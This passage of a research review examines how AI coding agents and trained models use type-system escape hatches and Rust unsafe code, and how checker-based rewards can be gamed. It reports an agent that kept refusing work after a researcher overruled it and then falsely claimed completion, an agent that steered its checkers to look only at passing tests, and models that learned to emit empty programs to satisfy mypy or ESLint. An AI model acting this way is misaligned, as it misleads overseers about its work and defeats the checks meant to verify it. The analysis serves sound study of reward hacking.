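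The compiler reported 633 errors at the start and none at the end, but the agents inserted about 409 suppression comments along the way, roughly one for every 200 lines. Pohle judges 383 of these comments (about 94 percent) necessary, and they followed the agents' instructions. He classes the other 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent silenced an error everywhere it appeared instead of fixing its single source. A simple count would be misleading because it would make these agents look far worse than those in the pull request study, even though most of their comments were needed. The abstract's phrase "resolves all 633 initial type errors" is equally misleading as a measure of success, since it covers both repaired and silenced errors.

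*CodeCureAgent* (2025), which handles Java warnings from the code-quality scanner SonarQube, also treats suppression as an acceptable result. One part of the system decides whether a warning is a real problem, and another part then fixes or suppresses it. Deciding this before the repair begins gives the agent less freedom to suppress a warning just because it is hard to fix. The agent is also prompted to prefer a comment on a single line to an annotation that could hide future warnings across a whole class.

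### Other counts of agents' code

No one seems to have counted `Any`, `cast` and `type: ignore` in agents' Python pull requests for comparison with the TypeScript study. For human-written Python, *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025) found 28,478 uses of `Any` in 221 GitHub projects that use mypy, or about 129 per project. It also found 652 `type: ignore[override]` comments, which let a subclass method break the rules set by its parent class. The paper doesn't divide these totals by lines of code, so they can't be compared directly with the TypeScript figures.

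Their main interest is why people write `Any`, and they describe eight patterns. The largest that they counted involves dictionaries whose keys lead to values of different types:

```python
def next_age(person: dict[str, Any]) -> int:
    return person["age"] + 1
```

A dictionary might map `"age"` to a number and `"name"` to text, which a plain dictionary type can't express. In the 221 projects, 6,831 function signatures used `Any` for dictionary values. Other uses of `Any` were avoidable. One project used it as the return type of a function that always raises an exception, although Python has the more precise `Never`. Some methods returned `Any` where `Self`, which mypy has supported since version 1.0, would have been more exact.

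Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of agents' code in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They ran ESLint, the Python linter Pylint and a security scanner on the files changed in 302,600 commits by five AI assistants, before and after each commit, and found that the commits introduced 484,366 problems. In JavaScript and TypeScript, the most common were unused variables (28,272 cases), and the fifth most common was a risky way of building file paths (8,677). The use of `any` isn't among the top five. It may have been less common than these problems, or ESLint's rule against it, which belongs to an add-on, may have been switched off.

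Liu and colleagues' before-and-after design would suit a study of escape hatches. They found that AI commits removed slightly more code smells (signs of code that is hard to maintain) than they introduced, 439,817 compared with 432,748. They also tracked each new problem to the latest version of its project, where 22.7 percent were still present. The same method could show whether agents' `any`s are temporary placeholders or stay in the code. A study of escape hatches would also need a comparison with human-written code, which this study lacks.

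*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) did compare AI-generated code with matched human code, adjusting for size. It counted alerts from CodeQL, a scanner for bugs and security flaws, and found 10.04 per thousand lines in AI-generated code and 13.56 in human code. In TypeScript, the two had similar rates of high-risk alerts. These alerts aren't escape hatches, so the result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, but it gives no sign that agents generally write more careless code, line for line.

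### Whether project rules help

Many projects now give agents a file of instructions, and "don't use `any`" would be an obvious rule to include. Lee and colleagues did not study the effect of such rules, so their figures mix projects that forbid `any` with projects that don't.

*ContextCov* (2026) suggests two reasons why agents break written rules. An agent may overlook a rule, or it may prioritise following common patterns in the nearby code or finishing quickly. These explanations are plausible, but they come from examining the instruction file of Microsoft's VS Code editor and asking an agent how it would handle various tasks, which doesn't measure how often each one applies. If nearby patterns do matter, an agent will probably write more `any`s in a project that already has many, so a fair comparison between agents and people would have to use the same projects.

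An automatic check still works when an agent overlooks a written rule. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) advises against repeating in an instruction file what a linter already enforces, because the linter is cheaper and completely consistent. For example, ESLint can reject every explicit `any`. But an agent can also satisfy the linter with a type assertion or a comment that disables the rule, so measuring a rule's effect requires counting the other escape hatches too.

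### What `any` costs in practice

Bogner and Merkel compared how often each of their 305 applications used `any` with four measures of quality. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely:

- code smells per line: 0.26
- cognitive complexity per line, an estimate of how hard code is to follow: 0.19
- average time that bug reports stayed open: 0.17
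- share of commits that fixed bugs: −0.04, which is not statistically significant

The first three correlations are significant but weak. A correlation of 0.26 means that the ranking by `any` accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the ranking by code smells. `any` might not cause even that much, because inexperienced or hurried developers could both use `any` more and write code with more smells, and Bogner and Merkel couldn't control for experience. They conclude that developers don't always need to avoid `any`.

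The lack of a link between `any` use and bug fixes is harder to interpret. Bogner and Merkel identified fixes by searching commit messages for "bug" and "fix", and a project that looks for bugs more carefully will also record more fixes. They think TypeScript developers may document bugs more thoroughly than JavaScript developers, which could help explain why bug fixes made up a higher share of commits in the TypeScript projects (20.6 percent against 12.6). As they acknowledge, this wouldn't explain why TypeScript projects with less `any` had no fewer fixes than those with more.

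Experiments on individual bugs do show a benefit from types. Gao and colleagues added type annotations by hand to code from JavaScript projects containing 400 bugs, and found that a type checker would have caught 60 of them, or 15 percent. Nsofor and Greenman cite a similar study of 400 Python bugs with a comparable result. They also cite a smaller study of 40 Python bugs. Type checkers found 35 percent of those bugs in the original code and 72 percent after researchers added types.

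These findings are compatible with Bogner and Merkel's. If types catch about 15 percent of bugs, and `any` switches off checking in only a small part of a typical project, its effect on the total number of bugs would be small. Differences in testing, users and subject matter could easily hide it. The effect could be much larger in a project that uses `any` everywhere, or in one where much of the program depends on a single value typed as `any`.

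`any` may harm readability more than correctness. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) suggests that TypeScript code may be easier to understand because type annotations serve as documentation, but `any` doesn't tell readers what type a value has. This would fit Bogner and Merkel's finding that `any` is linked to more complex code and slower bug resolution.

No study yet connects `any` in agents' code to later bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) measured what happened after agents' commits, but did not look at `any` specifically. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human commits. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous commit to that file was Claude Code's only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. For OpenHands and Aider, the ratios were 0.38 and 0.56. These results are evidence against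 a large increase in bugs from agents, but a bug can be much older than the last commit to a file, and people may give agents the safer tasks. A more informative test would be to track individual uses of `any` in agents' code and check whether the lines that depend on them need more fixes than similar lines with precise types.

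## How much unsafe code do models write when they translate C to Rust?

Rust's main escape hatch is the `unsafe` keyword, and translating from C gives a model a strong reason to use it. The amount of `unsafe` code in the output seems to depend more on the instructions than on program size. Models write almost none when they translate short programs. A system that banned `unsafe` and checked for it produced none on programs of up to 23,000 lines. A port of more than half a million lines, with clean-up left for later, contained 13,365 `unsafe` blocks.

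### Why `unsafe` is the easy translation

C lets a program keep any number of pointers to the same memory and write through all of them. Safe Rust gives every value a single owner and allows either several read-only references to it or one reference that can change it at any moment. Raw pointers are exempt from these rules, so most of C has a direct counterpart in unsafe Rust. A C pointer becomes a raw pointer, a union stays a union, and a global variable becomes a `static mut`, which a program can read or change only inside `unsafe`.

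In this C example, the caller passes the same variable to a function twice:

```c
void add_years(int *age, const int *years) { *age += *years; }

int n = 20;
add_years(&n, &n);   // n is now 40
```

A literal translation keeps the pointers:

```rust
unsafe fn add_years(age: *mut i32, years: *const i32) { *age += *years; }

let mut n = 20;
let p = &mut n as *mut i32;
unsafe { add_years(p, p) };
assert_eq!(n, 40);
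```

Replacing the pointers with safe references isn't enough. The function would compile, but the compiler would reject the call `add_years(&mut n, &n)`, because one reference could change `n` while another was reading it. A safe translation can instead take the second number by value, and the caller has to copy it first:

```rust
fn add_years(age: &mut i32, years: i32) { *age += years; }

let mut n = 20;
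let years = n;
add_years(&mut n, years);
assert_eq!(n, 40);
```

Both Rust versions compile and pass the same test, but the unsafe one would also accept a null pointer or the address of freed memory.

In a larger program, a change like this can spread to many functions. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C library for quadtrees, which store points on a plane. One function passes both a tree and its root to a helper, which changes the root but needs only one field from the rest of the tree. GPT-4o's translation failed to compile because it mutably borrowed the tree twice. The fix was to pass that field separately and update every caller. A model that translates one function at a time isn't given the callers, but it can avoid the problem by using a raw pointer.

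### Counting blocks, lines and pointers

Researchers measure unsafe code in several ways:

- the share of files with at least one `unsafe` block
- the number of `unsafe` blocks
- the number of lines inside `unsafe` blocks or functions
- the number of raw pointer dereferences, which read or write memory through a raw pointer
- the number of unsafe casts, such as a cast from a reference to a raw pointer

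These measures can disagree about which of two programs is better. Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026), in *LLM4C2Rust*, had three OpenAI models translate seven C programs from GNU Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools. The first pass allowed unsafe code. In the second pass, the models received extracts from Rust's documentation and instructions to make the code safer. Two of the results look like this:

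| Translation | Version | `unsafe` blocks | Lines inside `unsafe` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, `split` | First | 5 | 99 |
| | Revised | 7 | 19 |
| o3-mini, `cat` | First | 39 | 52 |
| | Revised | 20 | 66 |

GPT-4o replaced a few long unsafe blocks with more short ones, so its block count rose but its count of unsafe lines fell sharply. o3-mini's program ended up with fewer blocks but more unsafe lines. A model could game a reward based on either count without changing what the program does. Merging neighbouring blocks lowers the block count, and wrapping each unsafe expression separately can lower the line count.

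The study's counts of dereferences and casts are harder to interpret because they come from the compiler's error messages. One of the error codes, E0133, means that an unsafe operation appears outside any `unsafe` block, and wrapping the operation in `unsafe` removes the error. A dereference count of zero can therefore mean either that the raw pointers are gone or that they are now inside `unsafe` blocks, so this measure can reward using the escape hatch. In GPT-4o's translation of `cat`, the dereference count fell from 29 to 0, but the number of unsafe lines also fell, from 97 to 2, so the improvement was probably real.

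Across all seven programs, the revised translations contain 42 unsafe lines for GPT-4o, 32 for GPT-4-Turbo and 357 for o3-mini, down from 284, 223 and 626 after the first pass. The original C programs have 6,544 lines in total. o3-mini often added a directive that forbids unsafe code to files that still contained `unsafe` blocks, which the compiler rejects. Bedell and colleagues' measures don't include a test of whether the translations behave like the originals, so the models may have removed some unsafe code by dropping features that needed it.

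### Short programs contain almost none

*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that translates C to Rust with a language model, then checks and repairs the result in a loop, giving the model advice suited to each kind of error. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on C solutions to 104 programming-contest problems. They compared it with single attempts by the same model and with c2rust, which translates by fixed rules without a language model.

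| | Files with any `unsafe` | Lines inside `unsafe` | Programs that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2rust | 100% | 97.94% | 96.15% |
| GPT-4o mini, one attempt | 1.05% | Under 0.1% | 25.18% |
| AdaTrans | 1.19% | Under 0.1% | 81.09% |

The 97.94 percent figure is therefore c2rust's and reflects a fully literal translation. AdaTrans's 1.19 percent is one program per run, out of about 84 that passed the tests. The unsafe program that recurred came from C code with global lookup tables, which the model copied as `static mut` variables.

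Liu and colleagues write that models frequently use `unsafe` to silence the compiler, and they credit AdaTrans's repair advice with nearly eliminating it. Their figures give little support to either claim, since the plain model used `unsafe` about as rarely without the advice. But AdaTrans's rate covers only the final versions of programs that passed the tests, so it leaves out any `unsafe` in failed translations or earlier drafts. On one problem, the model used `static mut` in its first draft and again after the loop made it start over. It switched to ordinary parameters and lists only after a second restart.

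Contest solutions also rarely need unsafe code when translated. Each is a single file that reads input, computes an answer and prints it, so Rust's standard collections can usually replace the C pointers.

### Whole projects

Yuan and colleagues worked with 16 C projects of 154 to 14,829 lines. Their tool, PtrTrans, first traces how pointers are used across a project and records which own their data, which can change it and which can be null. It then gives GPT-4o the relevant facts for each piece of code, along with a rule against `unsafe` blocks and raw pointers.

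The 16 translations contained 85 unsafe functions and expressions. In the same projects, Crown, a rule-based tool, left 141,866, and PR², which uses a language model, left 134,185. Both tools start from c2rust's output and try to make it safer. Yuan and colleagues ran PR² with GPT-4o too, so its gap with the 16 translations doesn't come from the model. Starting from the C code, with a ban on unsafe code and information about the pointers, left far less unsafe code than starting from Rust that was already unsafe.

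None of the ten projects under 4,000 lines contained any unsafe code, which might suggest that the problem grows with size. The six larger projects don't show a steady increase, though:

| Project | Lines of C | Unsafe functions and expressions | Functions translated without a stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| binn | 4,426 | 35 | 92.4% |
| libzahl | 4,655 | 0 | 69.5% |
| lil | 5,670 | 0 | 80.1% |
| heman | 13,762 | 14 | 93.4% |
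| lodepng | 14,153 | 16 | 91.9% |
| bzip2 | 14,829 | 20 | 88.0% |

The smallest of the six has the most unsafe code. The kind of code probably matters more than the number of lines, because most of the remaining unsafe code handles memory directly. For example, the C version of bzip2 allocates memory and checks whether the allocation failed. PtrTrans copied both steps using Rust's low-level allocation function, which requires `unsafe`. Rust's growable array, `Vec`, would often do the same job safely.

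The last column shows another way to get a low count. If PtrTrans can't make a function compile within its repair limit, it substitutes a stub with the right signature and only `unimplemented!()` as its body. The project still compiles, but the program stops if it ever calls the stub. The two large projects without unsafe code, libzahl and lil, also have the most stubs. Perhaps PtrTrans replaced the functions that would have needed `unsafe` with stubs, although six projects are too few to rule out a coincidence.

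On average, about 82 percent of the functions in the smaller projects passed their unit tests, compared with 68 percent in the larger ones. Correctness therefore declined with project size more clearly than safety did.

### Interpreters with an enforced ban

The strictest test so far, which also uses bigger programs, is in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Each had between 6,332 and 23,271 lines of C. Their system, Reboot, uses a team of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It strips the C program down to a minimal version, translates that, and then restores the features step by step. One agent runs the tests and looks for cheating, and another rejects any translation that contains `unsafe`.

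None of the six final programs has an `unsafe` block or a raw pointer, and all of them pass every test the system had access to. They pass 62 to 92 percent of tests it had never seen. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost about $460 to $1,780, and needed one to eleven short interventions by a person.

The ban on unsafe code had to be enforced. While translating picoc, an interpreter for a subset of C, one agent said that removing the remaining unsafe code was "infeasible". A researcher overruled it and suggested another approach. The agent then repeatedly reported that it had finished, although the reviewing agent kept pointing out `unsafe` blocks. A simple loop that stops when the code compiles and passes its tests could have left those blocks in place.

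Reboot also translated `tail` and `split`, and its versions contain no unsafe code and pass all 641 provided tests. GPT-4o's revised versions of the same two tools in Bedell and colleagues' study have 19 unsafe lines each. The models and methods differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ban, but Reboot's versions show that neither program needs `unsafe` in its own code.

For each C project, *CRUST-Bench* (2025) supplies a safe Rust interface and tests, and the translation has to fit both. If the interface declares `age: &mut i32`, the model can't change that parameter to a raw pointer, so it has to deal with ownership. The interface alone doesn't rule out unsafe code, because a function with a safe signature can still contain an `unsafe` block.

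| | Lines of C per program | Rule on `unsafe` | `unsafe` in the output | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTrans | Short single files | Repair advice favours safe code | One program per run | 81% of programs pass |
| LLM4C2Rust with GPT-4o | 333 to 2,205 | Allowed, then discouraged | 42 lines in 7 programs | Not among the measures |
| PtrTrans | 154 to 14,829 | Forbidden in the prompt | 85 functions and expressions in 16 projects | 68 to 82% of functions pass, on average |
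| Reboot | 6,332 to 23,271 | Forbidden and checked | None | 62 to 92% of unseen tests pass |

The largest programs in the table have the least unsafe code, so size alone doesn't force a model to use it. But the larger programs were also translated by stronger models under stricter rules. Measuring the effect of size would require translating small and large programs with the same model and the same instructions.

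### The Bun port

The largest case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It was written mainly in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks in the port on May 21. A commenter whose count was reposted in *AI and Rust triggers*, a FreeBSD forums thread, found 10,428 lines containing `unsafe {`, spread over about half of the Rust files. The counts may differ because of their dates or search patterns. The commenter also counted 732,281 lines of Rust code, which, with the audit's figure, gives about 18 blocks per thousand lines.

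Sumner asked for a port that resembled the Zig code line by line, to preserve Bun's behaviour and let the team keep maintaining it. He planned to reduce the unsafe code later, so the unsafe blocks aren't evidence that the model took a shortcut. The audit estimates that about 9,300 of the blocks could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. Three causes account for two-thirds of the blocks: performance, patterns carried over from Zig, and calls to code in other languages. Bun relies on several C and C++ libraries, and Rust's compiler can't check what happens inside them.

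The audit is AI-generated, and its estimates are less certain than its count. Two automatic classifiers independently judged samples of the blocks, and a third step settled their disagreements. This process covered only the four largest patterns, and the figures for the others are estimates.

The audit describes the port as unreleased, but it was soon in use. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and Willison found signs of it in his own installation. Neither account gives the number of the 13,365 blocks that remained by then.

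### What a low count can hide

A translation can score well on safety by using stubs, even if it isn't a good translation. It can also score well by moving unsafe code into a library. During the picoc translation, a person had to decide which unsafe operating-system functions to drop and which to call through Rust libraries with safe interfaces. Using a well-tested library is usually sensible, since many people can check the same unsafe code instead of each writing their own. But counting `unsafe` only in the project's own files will then give zero, even though the program still depends on it.

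An extreme version of this occurred when Wang and colleagues tried to translate pocketpy, a Python interpreter, without first breaking the work into steps. One agent produced a program that ran the original C version. Rust can start another program without `unsafe`, so counting unsafe code would not have revealed the problem, and the output would have matched the original's. The system caught this, but after a restart, the agent in charge began asking the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. This is clearly gaming, but it happened while the system was working on a task, so it isn't evidence about what a reward taught the model.

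More often, the translation is safe but behaves differently from the original C. AdaTrans's developers tested a simpler loop that stopped as soon as the code compiled. About 97 percent of its translations compiled, but only 47 percent passed the tests. They also ran PtrTrans on their contest problems, and 94 percent of its translations compiled but 11 percent passed. PtrTrans was designed for larger projects, and stubs may explain part of that gap.

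Safe code can also stop the program or leak memory. An array lookup past the end causes a panic, which normally stops the program with an error. This is much better than corrupting memory, but it can still take a server offline. Liu and colleagues note that models sometimes use `Box::leak`, a safe function that keeps a value in memory indefinitely, to get past an error about a value that doesn't live long enough.

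`Box::leak` is sometimes correct, as a bug in the Bun port shows. The model's code passed a data channel to a C library that would close it later, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used freed memory, and a Bun function that runs after the channel closes would have freed it again. The code compiled without errors, and the excerpt Sumner published contains no `unsafe` keyword. A second copy of Claude, told to look for faults, found the bug. The fix was to call `Box::leak`, which was correct here because the Bun function frees the memory after the library closes the channel.

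A function can also look safe when it isn't. Suppose `add_years` keeps its raw pointers, but its author removes `unsafe` from the signature and wraps the function's body in an `unsafe` block instead:

```rust
fn add_years(age: *mut i32, years: *const i32) {
    unsafe { *age += *years; }
}
```

When a function is wrongly marked safe, its callers no longer need `unsafe`, so the total `unsafe` count falls with every call site. But any caller can now pass a null pointer without warning. Bun's audit found such functions in the port and recommends fixing them first, even though this won't lower the count.

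### What is known about the harm

Bedell and colleagues cite industry estimates that memory errors cause about 70 percent of reported security vulnerabilities. The best evidence that a safe translation removes such errors comes from Wang and colleagues. They put 20 publicly documented vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C, and translated it with Reboot. Then they ran the original attacks on both versions and examined the code by hand.

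| Type of vulnerability in C | Number | Eliminated | Replaced by another kind of failure | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, including overflows that lead to them | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Logic errors | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Running out of stack space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No attack could corrupt memory in the Rust version. Four of the memory errors turned into other failures, such as running out of memory. Two attacks that made the C program run out of stack space still worked, because Rust's rules don't prevent a function from calling itself too many times. The safety also slowed the programs. In five of the six translated interpreters, the typical test took 28 to 51 percent longer than in C.

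This experiment compares C with Rust that contains no `unsafe`, so it doesn't measure how much risk a given number of `unsafe` blocks adds. A more direct test would also translate the same vulnerable code with c2rust and run the attacks on that version. Because c2rust copies C's handling of memory, many of the vulnerabilities would probably remain.

The relationship is unlikely to be proportional. Many `unsafe` blocks are correct, and one faulty block can corrupt memory that safe code elsewhere depends on. Removing 9,300 blocks from Bun would leave people much less code to check by hand, but the program's memory safety would still depend on the remaining 4,000.

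## Does training on checker feedback teach models to use escape hatches?

Training on checker feedback can in principle teach models to use escape hatches, and the arithmetic of a common training algorithm shows how. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because no one seems to have published counts of `any`, `Any`, `type: ignore` comments or `unsafe` blocks across the steps of a training run. In published runs, models have gamed static checks in cruder ways, for example by writing programs that do nothing.

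### How a pass/fail reward can reinforce `any`

Many trainers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of programs for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards with one another. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, give the formula for a program's "advantage", leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

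A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the program's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In standard GRPO, every part of a program gets the same advantage, so an `any` in a passing program gets as much credit as the rest of the code.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of two TypeScript tasks and gets a reward of 1 for passing the type check and 0 for failing:

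| Task | Well-typed passes | Passes using `any` | Failures | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 2 | 3 | 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Harder | 0 | 2 | 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

On the easier task, the mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484, so each pass gets 0.375 / 0.484 ≈ 0.77, with or without `any`. On the harder task, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each pass gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73.

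The harder task reinforces only the escape hatch, and more than twice as strongly per program. One of the six failures may have precise types and only one small mistake, but it gets the same −0.58 as an attempt that makes no sense.

The easier task reinforces both kinds of pass, but not necessarily equally. A very simple model might have one adjustable score for each outcome, where a higher score makes that outcome more likely. One training step of size 1, using the standard softmax formula, would raise well-typed programs from 25 to 29 percent of attempts and `any` programs from 38 to 48 percent. The `any` programs gain more only because the model already writes them more often. Real models have billions of shared parameters and won't follow this sketch exactly, but it suggests that the effect of training depends partly on how often the model used `any` beforehand.

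If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero. A model that solves every task with `any` therefore gets no push towards better types.

Making the type check a small part of the reward doesn't always help either. Suppose tests make up 90 percent of the reward and the type check 10 percent. If all eight attempts at the harder task fail every test, the two `any` programs get 0.1 and the others get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight, so the advantages are again +1.73 for the `any` programs and −0.58 for the others.

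### A reward that uses mypy

The closest published test of a type-checker reward comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model on 2,038 Python problems and tested them on 519 others. The reward was

r = α · r_quality + (1 − α) · r_function.

The quality term r_quality is 1 if mypy reports nothing and 0 otherwise, and r_function is the share of unit tests that the program passes. A program that doesn't run gets −1 instead. The overview of the method describes the two terms as averaged, which makes α one half. At that weight, these programs would get the following rewards:

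| Program | mypy term | Test term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, with one type error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, with `Any` for every type | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with precise types | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom two rows tie because Python doesn't enforce annotations, so replacing `float` with `Any` normally changes no test result. Adding tests to the reward discourages empty programs but not the use of `Any`.

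One of their examples, simplified here, shows how `Any` could satisfy mypy:

```python
def to_fahrenheit(t: str, scale: str):
    if scale == "C":
        return (t * 9/5) + 32
    return (t - 273.15) * 9/5 + 32
```

mypy reports a missing return type and two arithmetic operations that don't work on text. The right fix is to annotate both `t` and the return value as `float`. Annotating both as `Any` removes the same three errors, and so would `type: ignore` comments on the affected lines. mypy has an option that forbids writing `Any`, but even `--strict` leaves it off. Yao and colleagues don't give their mypy settings.

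To separate the effects of the two terms, they also trained copies of each model on the tests alone and on mypy alone:

| Model | Trained on | Passes all tests | Passes mypy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Neither | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | Tests | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | mypy | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | Neither | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
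| | Tests | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | mypy | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The smallest model, trained on mypy alone, clearly gamed the checker. Its programs passed mypy on all but one of the 519 problems but passed the tests on only 23. In earlier experiments by Yao and colleagues with a security benchmark, a model trained only on a quality score learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments.

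The larger models didn't collapse like this. Training on mypy alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's test score by only 2.5 percentage points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 3.3. With the combined reward, the largest model did as well on the tests as the copy trained only on tests, and it passed mypy about six times as often.

It isn't clear how much of that improvement reflects better types. mypy reports a missing return type only when a particular option is on, so the low scores before training may largely reflect functions without annotations. The models could have raised their scores by learning to write any annotations, including `Any`. A function that uses `Any` throughout gives a reader about as much information as one with no annotations, but only the function with `Any` can pass under these settings.

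Yao and colleagues report pass rates but don't mention `Any` or `type: ignore`, so their results don't show which kind of annotation the models learned to write. The problems were probably easy to annotate. The average solution has only 152 tokens, and a version of the largest model fine-tuned on well-annotated solutions, without any checker reward, passed mypy 86.9 percent of the time. If precise types were that easy to write, the models had little need for `Any`. A project with complicated data structures would be a better test.

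### Rewarding a linter score

Training on a static check doesn't always make a model's code worse. In the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, one reward was the linter Pylint's score out of 10, divided by 10. They kept Pylint's version and rules fixed during training and calculated the reward only for programs that parsed.

These are the percentages of problems that their two models solved after training on each reward. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed the tests.

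| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity to a correct solution | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Output contains code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |

The Pylint reward beat the test reward in all four columns, which is evidence against the idea that models always find a way to game a static check. But in the last row, DiffuCoder solved 65.2 percent of the HumanEval problems after training on a reward that checked only whether its output contained any code. Most of DiffuCoder's gain from using the Pylint reward instead of the test reward may therefore have little to do with what Pylint measures.

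The Pylint reward was also less reliable when Ouyang and colleagues revealed part of the correct solution during training. When they revealed a random three quarters of it, DiffuCoder's HumanEval score was 32.1 percent with the Pylint reward and 53.3 percent with the test reward.

Accuracy can't show whether the models learned to silence the linter, because a program can suppress Pylint warnings with comments that don't affect whether it passes its tests.

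### Web pages that compile but show nothing

Yang and colleagues found much clearer gaming when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. Their full reward includes scores from a language model that reads the code, but in one experiment they removed those scores and kept only a compile check and the findings of the linter ESLint. Each fatal ESLint error carried a penalty of 0.5, each ordinary error 0.1 and each warning 0.02.

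The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74 percent, but their visual quality, rated by another model, stopped improving. The model had learned to write a bare outline of a page. In the published example, a user asked for a crop rotation planner. The output has a heading, two labelled input boxes and a string of meaningless words, but the browser shows a blank page.

This example isn't an escape hatch, because nothing in it tells a type checker to ignore an error. Yang and colleagues call the reward "purely syntactic", so it probably tested types very little. The compile check may also have been unusually lenient. The training system recorded a success even though the example contains two unterminated strings and stray text that a React compiler would normally reject. Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so another run might have gone differently.

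The result shows that a model may keep very little of the requested program when only static checks determine its reward. Writing `any` would be a modest shortcut by comparison. The model may not even need `any`, since an almost empty program contains little code that could cause a type error.

### Half credit for code that compiles

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to repair C and C++ projects that didn't compile. They note that a repair can satisfy the compiler without fixing the problem, for example by commenting out the faulty line, replacing a function with a stub, or returning from a function before it reaches the error.

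Their layered reward has three levels:

- 0 if the project still doesn't compile
- 0.5 if it compiles but the repair is wrong
- 1 if it compiles and another language model judges the repair equivalent to the developer's own

They compared the layered reward with a reward of 1 for any repair that compiled. Under the compile-only reward, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or declined slightly. Under the layered reward, correct repairs became steadily more common. The complete method, which also scored individual steps, raised the share of correct repairs from 38.5 to 53.5 percent on 400 test cases.

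The half credit works well when a group contains some correct repairs, because the shortcuts then gain very little. Suppose two attempts are correct, three compile through a shortcut and three fail. The compile-only reward gives +0.77 to each of the five attempts that compile. The layered reward gives +1.44 to each correct repair, +0.16 to each shortcut and −1.12 to each failure.

Capping the reward for shortcuts at 0.5 doesn't help when no sampled repair is correct. If two samples use shortcuts and six fail, their rewards are 0.5 and 0. GRPO rescales rewards within the group, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the shortcuts had received full credit. A layered reward can therefore still teach shortcuts on the hardest tasks.

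Li and colleagues also tested a reward that gave shortcuts no credit. They took a model partly trained with the layered reward and continued its training with a reward of 1 for correct repairs and 0 for everything else. It repaired 47.5 percent of cases correctly, compared with 48.0 percent for a copy that kept the layered reward, a difference of only two cases in 400. Its compile rate was also lower, at 84.25 percent against 86.25 percent. Removing the half credit might do more harm at the start of training, when correct repairs are rare and a reward without a middle level would often give the model nothing to learn from.

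### Does compiler feedback increase `unsafe`?

Research on C-to-Rust translation comes closer to a direct answer, because some researchers who train models for this task also report how much unsafe code the models write. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with no penalty for `unsafe`. A translation scores −1 if it doesn't compile or passes no tests. Otherwise, its score is the share of tests it passes. A second reward term comes from a model that rates the reasoning behind the translation.

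Luo and colleagues report that their system reduced the rate of `unsafe` code by about 13 percent on two sets of functions, one from Huawei and one from the Linux kernel, while also producing more translations that compiled.

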